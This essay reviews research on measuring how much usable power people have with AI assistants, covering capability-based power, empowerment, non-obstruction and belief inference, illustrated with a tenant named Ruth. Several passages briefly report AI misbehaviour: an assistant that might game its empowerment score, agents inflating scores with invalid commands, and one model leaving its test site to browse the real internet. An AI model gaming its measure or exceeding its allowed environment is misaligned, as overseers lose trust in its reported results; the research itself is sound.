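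The list of goals also determines whether the measure reflects what a person understands. When Ruth chose between a fixed and a variable mortgage, she could get either, so a list with just those two goals gives her 1 bit. If the list also includes still being able to afford the payments after interest rates rise, her policy for that goal has to be a prediction of which mortgage she would choose if she wanted that. If she doesn't see how the type of mortgage affects her future payments, her choice is no better than chance, and her capability for that goal is 0.5. Working through her budget with her would raise her capability.

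In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. But this brings back the problem of the keypad with a display, where Ruth gets 13.3 bits because she can make it show any code she likes.

One of those goals is "the display reads 7302 and the door is open". Anyone who pursues it knows what to type, so describing the goal this way gives Ruth the code. The heating refund raises the same problem, because a model of what she would do if she wanted the refund easily becomes a model of someone who has heard of it. "Have £200 more in the bank by March" is a safer goal, because a person can want that without knowing about the scheme. The calculation then shows how likely she is to come across the refund while looking for money. A modeller therefore has to describe each goal in terms Ruth could think of before anyone tells her about the code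 or the refund.

### Where do her beliefs enter?

The 2025 version explains how an assistant might predict what people do. It keeps two estimates of success apart. One, $V^m$, is the person's own estimate and guides their choices. The other, $V^e$, is the assistant's estimate of how those choices would turn out, and it alone goes into the score. The value that the person sees in an action $a_h$ is

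$$Q^m(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h}\sim\mu}\;\min_{a_r \in \mathcal{A}_r(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U_g(s') + \gamma_h V^m(s',g)\big]$$

where $U_g$ is 1 in states that attain the goal and 0 elsewhere.

The symbol $\mu$ stands for what the person expects other people to do, including which customs they will follow. Suppose Ruth is hurrying down a narrow corridor and expects an approaching neighbour to keep left. If he keeps right, they collide. She thought her chance of getting past was close to 1, but the score uses her actual chance, which is lower. Mistaken expectations usually reduce power like this, although Heitzig and Potham construct a case in which an assistant gains by encouraging them.

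The minimum is over $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$, the actions the assistant has not ruled out by a binding commitment, so the person in the model expects the worst of these. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. An assistant can improve the person's estimates by promising how it will respond, which makes the person's actions more useful to them.

Finally, the model mixes habits with deliberate choice. Deliberate choice follows a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^m}$. With $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and with a very large $\beta$ they almost always pick the action they consider best. The 2026 theory works with any goal-conditioned policy, and a model like this one remains as an example in an appendix.

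The formula allows for mistaken beliefs about people, but its innermost average uses the true dynamics. In the keypad example, Ruth therefore values the right code at 1 and every other code at 0, even if she has never seen the right one. With $\beta = 3$, she is about 20 times as likely to type the right code as any particular wrong one, so her chance of typing it is 0.2%. With $\beta = 12$, her chance is 94%. A high $\beta$ is supposed to represent a careful person, but here it makes her likely to type a code she doesn't know, because Boltzmann noise can describe slips and hasty decisions but not ignorance.

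A supplement to the 2025 version covers worlds that people can only partly observe. The policy depends on the person's *memory state*, the sequence of everything they have observed so far. If Ruth's memory is the same whether the code is 7302 or 4071, she has to act the same way in both cases, which is also what logicians require of uniform strategies. This correctly gives someone who doesn't know the code a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door. Ruth's memory also grows as she acts, so her policy can be to read the slip of paper in the kitchen drawer and then type the code, which makes her almost certain to open the door.

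As written, though, the supplement brings back the problem of false beliefs. It calculates $V^e$ by averaging over the states the person considers possible, weighted by their own beliefs. Suppose the landlord changes the code tonight and Ruth doesn't notice. Her memory hasn't changed, so her score doesn't either, although she can no longer get in. Using the actual state in the average would lower her score. Heitzig and Potham present their formulas as one of several possible versions, so the flaw looks fixable, but it would need fixing before the measure is used on someone who might have false beliefs.

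### Buttons without labels

Heitzig and Potham's clearest example of how this measure differs from empowerment is a pair of buttons. Suppose the assistant has time this evening to either cook dinner or clean the bathroom. It has two buttons, and Ruth may press one of them once.

If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational Ruth gets whichever task she wants. Both capabilities are 1 and her power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Now suppose the buttons have no labels. The assistant has decided what each one means and will obey, but Ruth doesn't know the code. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because each button has one certain result. But she can only guess, so each capability is 0.5 and her power is

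$$\log_2\big(0.5^2 + 0.5^2\big) = -1 \text{ bit.}$$

The score is negative because the list contains only the two final outcomes. Adding a goal that already holds, as coverage requires, would raise each sum by 1 without changing the order of the alternatives.

The assistant could also ignore the buttons and just cook dinner. Ruth's capability is then 1 for dinner and 0 for the bathroom, and her power is 0 bits, which is higher than with unlabelled buttons. This is odd, because if she is equally likely to want either task, she gets what she wants half the time in both cases. The difference comes entirely from reliability preference. At $\zeta = 1$, which the axioms exclude, both cases would score 0 bits.

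If Ruth sometimes presses the wrong button, labelled buttons score higher than cooking dinner unasked only when her chance of pressing the right one is above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%. Below that, an assistant maximising this score would decide for her. But many people would say that someone who gets what she wants 65% of the time with labelled buttons has more power than someone whose assistant doesn't ask.

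Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of the result about labels. Suppose one perfectly rational person thinks the assistant might take any action it hasn't ruled out, and the assistant can make binding commitments. If the person's goals don't concern the commitment itself, the assistant does at least as well by announcing the policy it would have followed anyway as by keeping it private. In practice, the assistant can't explain every detail of a complicated policy. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant with a few buttons could group similar goals and give each group a button.

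The measure gives an assistant no reason to hand over things a person can't use. In another of their examples, an assistant opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The assistant hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on useless switches would delay the next box. The person's power grows with every box, but the assistant's grows faster. A physical count would include the unreadable switches among the person's options once the person had them, but this measure leaves them out until somebody labels them.

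### Menus that are too long

An assistant that maximises empowerment would always make a menu longer, because each new item is another outcome. To see what this measure recommends, suppose each of $k$ items fulfils a different goal and the person chooses by a Boltzmann policy. The item they want is $e^\beta$ times as likely to be picked as any particular other item, so

$$C = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}, \qquad I = \log_2\big(k\,C^\zeta\big).$$

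A longer menu adds terms to the sum but shrinks each of them. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $e^\beta + k - 1 = \zeta k$, so the best length is

$$k^* = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted item | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1 |
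| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 |

For a fully rational person who makes a single choice, with $\zeta = 1$ and one goal per outcome, this measure would never fall below empowerment. The table shows how far below empowerment it can fall when people make errors.

With $\beta = 3$, the person gets the wrong item almost half the time even from the best menu. At the best length, the chance of success is close to $(\zeta - 1)/\zeta$ whenever $\beta$ is fairly large, so with $\zeta = 2$ it is about one half. With $\zeta = 3$, the best menu for the same person has nine or ten items, and they get what they want about 70% of the time. The axioms allow both values of $\zeta$, so they support the advice not to overwhelm people but don't determine how long a menu should be.

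The answer is just as sensitive to the model of the person. At $\beta = 2$ the best menu has about 6 items, and at $\beta = 4$ it has about 54. The model also treats all wrong items alike, so someone looking for a mild curry is as likely to end up with ice cream as with a hot curry. Headings or a search box could raise $\beta$ and make a much longer menu worthwhile, but an assistant allowed to change only the number of items would not discover this.

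### Asking for confirmation

The next example is about how often an assistant should check an order before carrying it out. Ruth wants one of two tasks, and at each step she picks the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. The assistant commits to a number $k$, meaning that it acts after an order and $k-1$ confirmations. If her answers disagree, it starts again from the beginning. Heitzig and Potham calculate her capability for each task as

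$$C_k = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\big)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted chance that she gives the right answer every time, and the denominator accounts for fresh starts.

With an error rate of 10% and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, acting on the first order gives a capability of 0.891. One confirmation raises it to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958. The best number is therefore $k = 2$, one order and one confirmation. With two answers, the assistant does the wrong task only if Ruth makes the same mistake twice in a row, which happens in 1% of rounds. A third answer would reduce this to 0.1%, but the extra delay and the extra chances to disagree with herself would lower capability by more than the fewer errors would raise it. The calculation assumes that the assistant maximizes only her current power, not her later power.

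An assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask for confirmation, since its score depends on which commands are available and ignores the chance that people give the wrong one. But the example covers only slips, because the formula treats each error as independent, so asking again gives the person another chance to answer correctly. Ruth lost her holiday photos because of a false belief, and she would have said yes however many times the phone asked "Are you sure?" She needed to be told that the copies on her laptop would be deleted too, and a confirmation that includes this information is worth more than the formula implies.

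### The experiment with a key and a door

The 2025 version also reports a small simulation in which an assistant and one simulated human move around a grid. The human wants to reach a green square but can't open the locked door in the way. The assistant doesn't know about the green square. It treats every open cell as a possible goal and learns by trial and error to raise the human's power, with $\zeta = 2$.

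Heitzig and Potham trained the assistant five times with different random seeds, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move aside so the human could pass. The assistant received no separate reward for any of these steps. It learned them because opening the door let the human reach many more cells.

The experiment shows that an assistant can learn useful behaviour from this score without knowing the human's goal, but it provides very little evidence about the role of the human's knowledge. The simulated human had been trained to reach each goal, with extra rewards for getting closer, so its policy represented a practised navigator who sometimes took a random step. A physical barrier stopped it, so ordinary reachability, calculated for the human, would also have risen when the door opened.

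In a better test, the two kinds of measure would lead to different choices. The door could be unlocked while the human believed it was locked, and the assistant could either tell the human or open a second door that the human would never find. An assistant guided by physical options might open the second door, while one guided by this measure should tell the human that the first is unlocked. Heitzig and Potham have called for tests with real people in larger environments. They also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour. An assistant with such a model could overestimate what people would manage to do, and take credit for giving them power they don't have.

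### Must every goal be protected?

Alexander Turner had used predictions of human behaviour for a related purpose in 2020. Turner's criterion, *non-obstruction*, asks whether turning an AI on leaves people worse off for any of a chosen set of goals $S$. It uses a function $\text{pol}(P)$ that gives the policy a person would follow for goal $P$. If $V_P$ is how well that policy would do, then the AI is non-obstructive when

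$$V_P(\text{on}) \;\ge\; V_P(\text{off}) \qquad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S.$$

Attainable utility, which Turner proposed earlier, assumed the best available policy. Non-obstruction includes the limits of the person's thinking in the comparison. Relative reachability gave no penalty for replacing the handle on Ruth's study door with a keypad and withholding the code. Non-obstruction counts this as obstruction because her chance of getting in falls from 1 to 1 in 10,000. It also catches some manipulation without defining it. If Ruth would end up buying blue shoes after talking to the assistant, whatever shoes she wanted beforehand, the assistant has obstructed most of the goals she could have had.

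Non-obstruction differs from capability-based power mainly in not allowing trade-offs between goals. Suppose Ruth is certain to succeed at one goal and has a 30% chance at another. An assistant changes both chances to 90%. Her power rises by 0.57 bits, but the assistant has obstructed the first goal. Someone who cares most about that goal would prefer Turner's rule. But a strict version of the rule would forbid almost anything useful, because most changes make some goal slightly harder. Turner therefore allows small losses.

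The comparison with "off" also makes non-obstruction a weaker demand. If Ruth wouldn't have heard about the heating refund without the assistant, an assistant that knows about it but doesn't tell her has not obstructed her. Telling her would raise her capability-based power, so an assistant maximising that score has a reason to do so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction alongside a formal requirement that an AI follow instructions to shut down.

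Turner meant the criterion as a way for people to think about what a given AI would do to them. Turner did not expect an AI to calculate it, and said that we can't work out the function $\text{pol}$ for real humans. Capability-based power needs the same function as an input, so every result that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove about this kind of power applies to the modelled human, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

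## How often do the physical and the usable counts disagree?

Nobody has measured how often physical and usable options differ in ordinary life. Theorems show that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and in a simulation, situations often ranked differently under the two kinds of score even though the simulated person knew everything. Researchers have trained assistants to empower people, but none varied what those people knew.

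### From success to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to capability-based power, the score built from a person's chances of attaining each goal they might have. The link is a quantity they call *goal revelation*. Suppose an observer watches Ruth without knowing which of $N$ equally likely goals she has. Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal $G$ and the path $\xi$, which is the sequence of states that follows. It is 0 if the path tells the observer nothing and $\log_2 N$ if it gives her goal away completely. The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

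$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

The term on the right is empowerment. The term next to it, $I(A \to \xi)$, is the influence of Ruth's actual behaviour on the path. The arrow means that it counts only the effect of her actions on later states, not the effect of those states on her later actions. This influence can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting and Ruth's way is one of them. Goal revelation can't exceed her influence, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

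The floor $B$ comes from her success rate. If no path fulfils two goals at once, the observer can guess her goal by looking at what she got, and will be right whenever she succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a limit $\varepsilon$ on the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information:

$$B = \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (N-1), \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - \frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}$$

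Here $I(s)$ is Ruth's capability-based power and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is no better than random guessing, $B$ is 0. Suppose Ruth has four possible goals and attains each 90% of the time. With $\zeta = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the floor $B$ is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. As long as her power isn't negative, $B$ rises whenever her power does, so ranking situations by either measure gives the same order.

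None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The two buttons for dinner and the bathroom show why, and where Ruth's knowledge matters. Suppose she is equally likely to want either task, and the assistant obeys whichever button she presses.

| What Ruth believes about the buttons | Floor $B$ (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Her influence (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
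| The right meanings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Nothing, so she presses at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The two meanings swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

When she presses at random, her press still decides what happens, so her influence is 1 bit. But she behaves the same way whichever task she wants, so the observer learns nothing about her goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this *aliasing*. When she has the meanings swapped, an observer who knows about the mistake can infer her goal perfectly, because a cleaned bathroom means she wanted dinner. Ignorance therefore lowers goal revelation, while a confident false belief can leave it unchanged, and only the floor falls in both cases.

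### A board of useless switches

Two counterexamples show how far apart the physical and usable counts can be. In one, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and has four possible goals, each of which is to be in a different room. There is also a board with seven switches that do nothing except change position. One assistant blocks the doors but lets the switches work, while the other opens the doors and freezes the switches.

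With the working switches, the person can flip any of the seven or wait, which makes eight distinguishable actions per step. Over three steps this gives $8^3 = 512$ paths, so empowerment is 9 bits. With the open doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the switches and leave the person unable to attain any goal, although the open doors would have made every goal certain.

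Longer horizons widen the gap. Over ten steps, the switches score 30 bits and the doors about 5.4. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment ranks the board higher whenever the board has at least one more switch than there are goals. A person could try to signal which room they want with the switches, but with only four goals, that would reveal at most 2 bits.

This is a serious objection to empowerment, but it isn't about ignorance, since the person may know exactly what every switch does and not care. You could fix the problem with a purely physical count of how many of the four rooms the person can reach, which would give the board a score of 0.

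### A working interface and a scrambled one

That repair doesn't help with the other counterexample. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, it fails in the same way whichever goal the person had. The path identifies the goal completely when the interface succeeds and gives no information about it when the interface fails, so goal revelation is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ bits.

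Now suppose somebody swaps the outcomes and the person goes on acting as before. Each goal still leads to a distinct outcome 90% of the time, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But that outcome is now always the wrong one, so the success rate falls from 90% to zero and the floor $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to 0. With more goals, the same happens under any rearrangement that moves every goal's outcome to a different goal, provided that people never reached the wrong goal by accident before.

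Both goals are still physically attainable, since the person could reach either by acting as if they wanted the other. The theorem keeps their behaviour fixed, so it describes somebody who hasn't noticed the swap. Of the two counterexamples, only this one isolates a false belief. It also shows that no score that stays the same when the goals are relabelled can guarantee any level of success, however well it is estimated.

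### Fifty thousand random states

Because counterexamples are built to make a point, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random situations. Each state offered eight actions and five outcomes, all of them goals, and the probability of each action leading to each outcome was random. They generated 1,000 sets of 50 states and checked which state in each set ranked highest on each score.

Goal revelation agreed with empowerment on the best state in 57.8% of the sets, and with the floor in 41.8%. Picking at random from 50 states would produce a match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. Many of the disagreements were also close. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

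Comparing empowerment with the floor is more relevant to physical and usable options, because the floor ranks states by the person's chances of success. The Kendall correlation between the two averaged 0.58, which means they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order and 21% in opposite orders. Agreement between the scores also fell as the worlds grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

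The simulated person always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal, which requires knowing exactly what every action does. The theory behind the simulation also assumes that the person, the assistant and the observer all see the full state. The simulation had no useless switches or scrambled outcomes. The 21% is therefore the disagreement that remains in randomly generated worlds after the main causes have been removed, not an estimate for kitchens or computers. The simulation also used $\zeta = 1$, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms exclude.

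At the opposite extreme, the person has no idea what any action does and picks one at random. Their chance of attaining a given goal is then the average of that goal's chances over the eight actions. Each action leads to exactly one of the five outcomes, so these averages add up to 1 in every state. With $\zeta = 1$, the person's power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits in all 50,000 states. The states' empowerment ranking would stay the same, although this person has no reason to prefer one state to another. Real people fall somewhere between the two extremes, but we can't determine where from the simulation.

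### A copilot for a lunar lander

Experiments on real assistants began with *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020). Its first experiment used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the human was walled in at the centre, an assistant that raised empowerment freed them to reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal succeeded in only half the trials when it treated every square as a possible goal. When it had just two candidates, one of them right, it always succeeded and was faster. The empowerment assistant assumed that the human could step onto any free neighbouring square, which describes the grid, not what the human knew.

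They then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's inputs but couldn't see where the flags were. It received a reward for successful landings and, in one version, a bonus for empowering the player. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten sequences of random actions.

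Each participant practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The average landing rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one, a highly significant difference. Players agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control higher on average with it, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. The empowering copilot helped mainly by steadying the lander. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing.

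A player's ignorance could not have changed the bonus, because the ten sequences are random and a given position gets the same score whether an expert or a beginner is playing. The player's knowledge could affect the copilot's training only through the other part of the reward, since players who understood the controls would land more often. The study also limited any effect of ignorance by having everyone learn the rules and practise first.

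Random sequences don't even give a reliable physical count. On Ruth's keypad, ten random codes would have only a 0.1% chance of including the right one, so the results would almost always all be "shut" and the spread would be zero. That score is roughly right for a stranger, but Ruth would get the same score if she knew the code. The measure can also count noise as control, since a gust of wind spreads out the final positions too. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the same amount of noise everywhere.

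### Measuring the influence people actually have

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces random actions with the person's own. Its score, often called *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time. The score is based on how the person acts, without maximising over all the ways they could act. The assistant learns to estimate this score from recorded behaviour and to act so that its total over time is high.

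A user's ignorance can change effective empowerment, but only by changing what the user does. Suppose Ruth wants the study door open half the time and shut half the time. Her effective empowerment at the keypad is 1 bit if she knows the code and almost 0 if she has to guess. If she is sure of an old code, it is 0 because the door stays shut whatever she wants. Channel capacity was 1 bit in all three cases, so effective empowerment is an improvement. But if Ruth mistakes the dinner button for the bathroom button and vice versa, her presses determine the outcome as reliably as ever, and she scores 1 bit while always getting the wrong thing.

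The score also has the same weakness as "actual empowerment", which is 0 for someone who always takes what she likes best. If Ruth knows the code and always wants to get in, she scores the same as someone who is sure of the wrong code.

Myers and colleagues used no human participants. In the grid with blocks, their assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' assistant with two blocks and much better with more. They also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a partner program trained to imitate human players.

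| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Spread of random outcomes | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The numbers are average game rewards. In the kitchen game, an assistant that used the older spread measure did worse than one that moved at random, although the same measure had worked for the lander. The imitation player saw the same complete state as the assistant. The comparison might have been more informative with a beginner who didn't know where the onions were.

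Myers and colleagues also argue that raising effective empowerment guarantees some average level of success over many possible goals. Their argument assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that really are better for their goals. Someone with swapped buttons does the opposite, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They don't address cases where people see only part of the state, which they leave to future work. They also warn that an assistant might game the score if it can restrict the information in its own observations.

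In the grid worlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the user and a bystander can see each other's goals, but the empowering assistant can't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of the environments. But the bystander lost physical options, and neither person was mistaken about which options remained.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

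Ellis and colleagues built the most realistic of these systems, a coding assistant that completes predictable text and stops where the programmer has something to decide. In their study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The baseline assistant was the same language model without the training, with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

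Participants preferred the empowering assistant and accepted more of its suggestions, though still only 8.1%. They also later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily have been chance. Its suggestions were also about half as long, averaging 44 characters against 82, so some of the preference may be for shorter interruptions and have little to do with empowerment. In simulated tests, however, just capping the length didn't produce the same gains. A language model played the programmer in those tests, and one version of the assistant raised the share of problems solved to 17.6%, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative.

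This score doesn't account for what a user doesn't know. A language model wrote the training programs as solutions to 4,138 problems, and the model used to estimate their predictability wasn't given the problem statements. No one's knowledge of programming was involved, so the assistant would have learned the same behaviour whether its future users were professionals or beginners.

What a language model can predict may differ from what a beginner understands, both when the assistant writes code and when it stops. A standard line that reads numbers from a file is highly predictable to the model, so the assistant writes it, and the beginner accepts code they couldn't explain or repair. When the program then needs a choice between two ways of storing the numbers, the assistant stops. That is the right moment to give an experienced programmer control, but a beginner is left with an empty line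 and may not know that there are two ways.

### The same world with a different mind in it

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* comes closest to testing knowledge separately from the world, though with AI agents instead of people. In one experiment, agents solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. When they could no longer write out their reasoning before each move, their effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. The disks and the legal moves hadn't changed, so channel capacity stayed the same.

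Another experiment resembles the case of Ruth's slip of paper in the kitchen drawer. An agent had to log in to a shop's administration site with a username and password that it could find on a hidden page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and failed when it could not. Logging in was physically possible for both versions, but only the version that could remember the password from one page to the next could use that option. The agent's effective empowerment rose when it typed the right password but not when it typed a wrong one.

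In most of the tests, agents with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks. But on a customer-service benchmark where every agent failed at least 93% of the tasks, the weaker agents scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. On another benchmark, one model earned a high score partly by leaving the test site and browsing the real internet. These exceptions are worrying for anyone who hopes to apply the score to confused people, because a person who doesn't understand a ticket machine can also produce many different error messages.

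### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would hold the physical options fixed and vary what people know about them. Each participant would face a panel with eight buttons, each of which starts a different household task. The participant would draw one of the tasks at random and get one press. The experimenter would give four groups the same wiring but different information. The power scores in the table use $\zeta = 2$ and count only the eight tasks as goals.

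| What the group sees | Empowerment (bits) | Expected success | Capability-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Correct labels, but one button is under an unmarked flap | 3 | 87.5% | 2.81 |
| No labels | 3 | 12.5% | −3 |
| Every label on the wrong button | 3 | 0% | minus infinity |

The expected figures assume that people never slip, trust the labels and don't look under the flap. Labels obviously help, so the useful result would be how far real people depart from these predictions. Some participants would lift the flap and, if given a second press, others would stop trusting the labels after one surprise.

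The experimenter should therefore also vary the number of free tries. One defence of empowerment is that people learn quickly, and this variation would show how quickly they have to learn for that defence to work.

A further stage would give the unlabelled panel to two assistants, one maximizing empowerment and the other capability-based power. Each has time either to label the eight buttons or to add a ninth, also unlabelled, that starts a new task. Labels leave empowerment at 3 bits, while the ninth button raises it to 3.17, so the first assistant would add the button. For a person with one press, labels raise capability-based power from −3 to 3 bits, while the ninth button lowers it to −3.34 because a random press is less likely to start any given one of the original eight tasks. The second assistant would therefore add the labels. The experimenter could count how many tasks people completed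 after each choice.

Even this would show only what happens on a panel built to separate the scores. A study of how often they disagree in practice would have to sample ordinary settings, such as phone menus, benefit applications or heating controls. It could list what each one permits, give people randomly chosen goals, and record which goals they attain. Repeating this for many pairs of designs would show how often people attain more goals with the design that permits more.

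## What would an AI have to find out and compute?

An AI needs a world model to count people's physical options, and it can use the same model for everyone in a building. To count usable options, it also needs to find out what each person believes, what they have ever thought of and what they can carry out. The study door has one correct code, but some residents know it, some remember an old one and some have never noticed the door.

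Heitzig and Potham take the model of human behaviour as given and leave training it for later. They expect general statistics about what people want to be enough for the list of goals, without data on any individual's goals. This is plausible for goals but not for knowledge, because an assistant can't use statistics about tenants to find out which code Ruth remembers.

### Reading beliefs from mistakes

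Mistakes are one source of evidence about what a person believes. Suppose the wires in Ruth's wheelchair are swapped again. She is in the kitchen, presses "right", and the chair bumps into the wall on her left. An observer who knows that she is trying to reach the study will conclude that she believes "right" still moves the chair right. If the observer instead assumes that she knows what the buttons do, it will conclude that she wants to stay in the kitchen.

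Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned the second kind of inference into an algorithm, four years before their work on scrambled keyboards. They assume that a person follows a Boltzmann policy, but judges the value of each action by their own beliefs about what it does:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat p}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a task that the observer already knows, $V(s')$ is the value the person expects from $s'$ onwards, and $\hat p$ is the person's own world model. The algorithm searches for the $\hat p$ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

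Several world models can fit the same record of behaviour. If Ruth only ever heads for the study, her behaviour also fits a belief that every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by recording people on several tasks, and sometimes by assuming that people expect only results that some action could really produce. They tested the method on a simulated user who had mixed up the direction buttons on a 49-square grid. The algorithm recovered the mix-up more accurately when it had data for more target squares, and when the mix-up was the same across the whole grid.

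They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Du and colleagues later used. The players crashed often, and the world model that best explained their play had the game running more slowly than it really did. An assistant used this model to work out where a player expected the lander to go, and fired whichever thruster would take it there. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less with this help, and both differences were highly significant. Their average rating for whether the game carried out their intended actions was 5.25 out of 7 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

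The results show that the fitted model was useful, but they don't prove that it matched what the players believed. The assistant also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier whatever a player believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The belief they recovered was also simple, since their world models for the game had seven adjustable numbers and only the game speed mattered much.

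The assistant learned from earlier players before helping a new one, and a model fitted afterwards to the new player alone came out the same, which is encouraging about the amount of data needed. An assistant can learn about a mistake that everybody makes from other people's behaviour, but it can't learn about Ruth's outdated code that way, because only she makes that mistake.

Later work often infers goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of a goal and a starting state, then gives more weight to the combinations that predict what the person does. For the keypad, two goals and 10,000 codes make 20,000 combinations. The method assumes the person knows the true state, so it can detect that Ruth knows something the observer doesn't, but not that she believes something false.

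*MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that keeps updating its estimate of a person's goals while it assists them. In the paper's tests, the simulated person plans by the shortest path and takes a random action 15% of the time. Training a helper on these random errors gives it no basis for predicting that someone will confidently type the same wrong code repeatedly.

### Why has she never claimed the refund?

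If a person never takes an option, an AI has no mistakes to learn from. For example, Ruth has never claimed her heating refund, and there are at least three possible reasons why.

| Why Ruth has never claimed | Claims so far | If somebody tells her about it | If somebody also fills in the form for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has never heard of it | 0 | She claims | She claims |
| She can't manage the form | 0 | She doesn't claim | She claims |
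| She doesn't want the money | 0 | She doesn't claim | She doesn't claim |

All three explanations predict the same record with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change their probabilities, and ten more years of watching wouldn't either. But Ruth needs information in the first case, practical help in the second and nothing in the third.

Even an action that somebody does take may reveal little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an assistant can infer about goals from one action. The limit applies whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. Suppose Ruth wants tea, and the only sensible way to start is to fill the kettle. If she wanted a hot-water bottle, she could equally well start by filling the kettle or by fetching the bottle. An assistant that initially thinks the hot-water bottle is twice as likely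 as tea will consider the two equally likely after seeing her fill the kettle, even though it assumes she is perfectly rational. If it had initially been any surer of the hot-water bottle, it would still think that more likely after seeing Ruth take the only sensible first step towards tea.

The same limit applies to knowledge. Someone who knows about only the front exit of a building will always use it, but someone who knows about both exits may use it every time too. If a person who knew about both chose between them at random, ten departures in a row by the front exit would favour the explanation that the person doesn't know about the other one by 1,024 to 1. But if a person who knew about both would always choose the front exit because it is nearer the bus stop, we couldn't tell even from a thousand departures whether the person knows about the other one.

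### What watching can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows exactly how the world works and what a person would do in every state, so more observation would add nothing to what the observer knows. The observer wants to split the person's policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. The split has to satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

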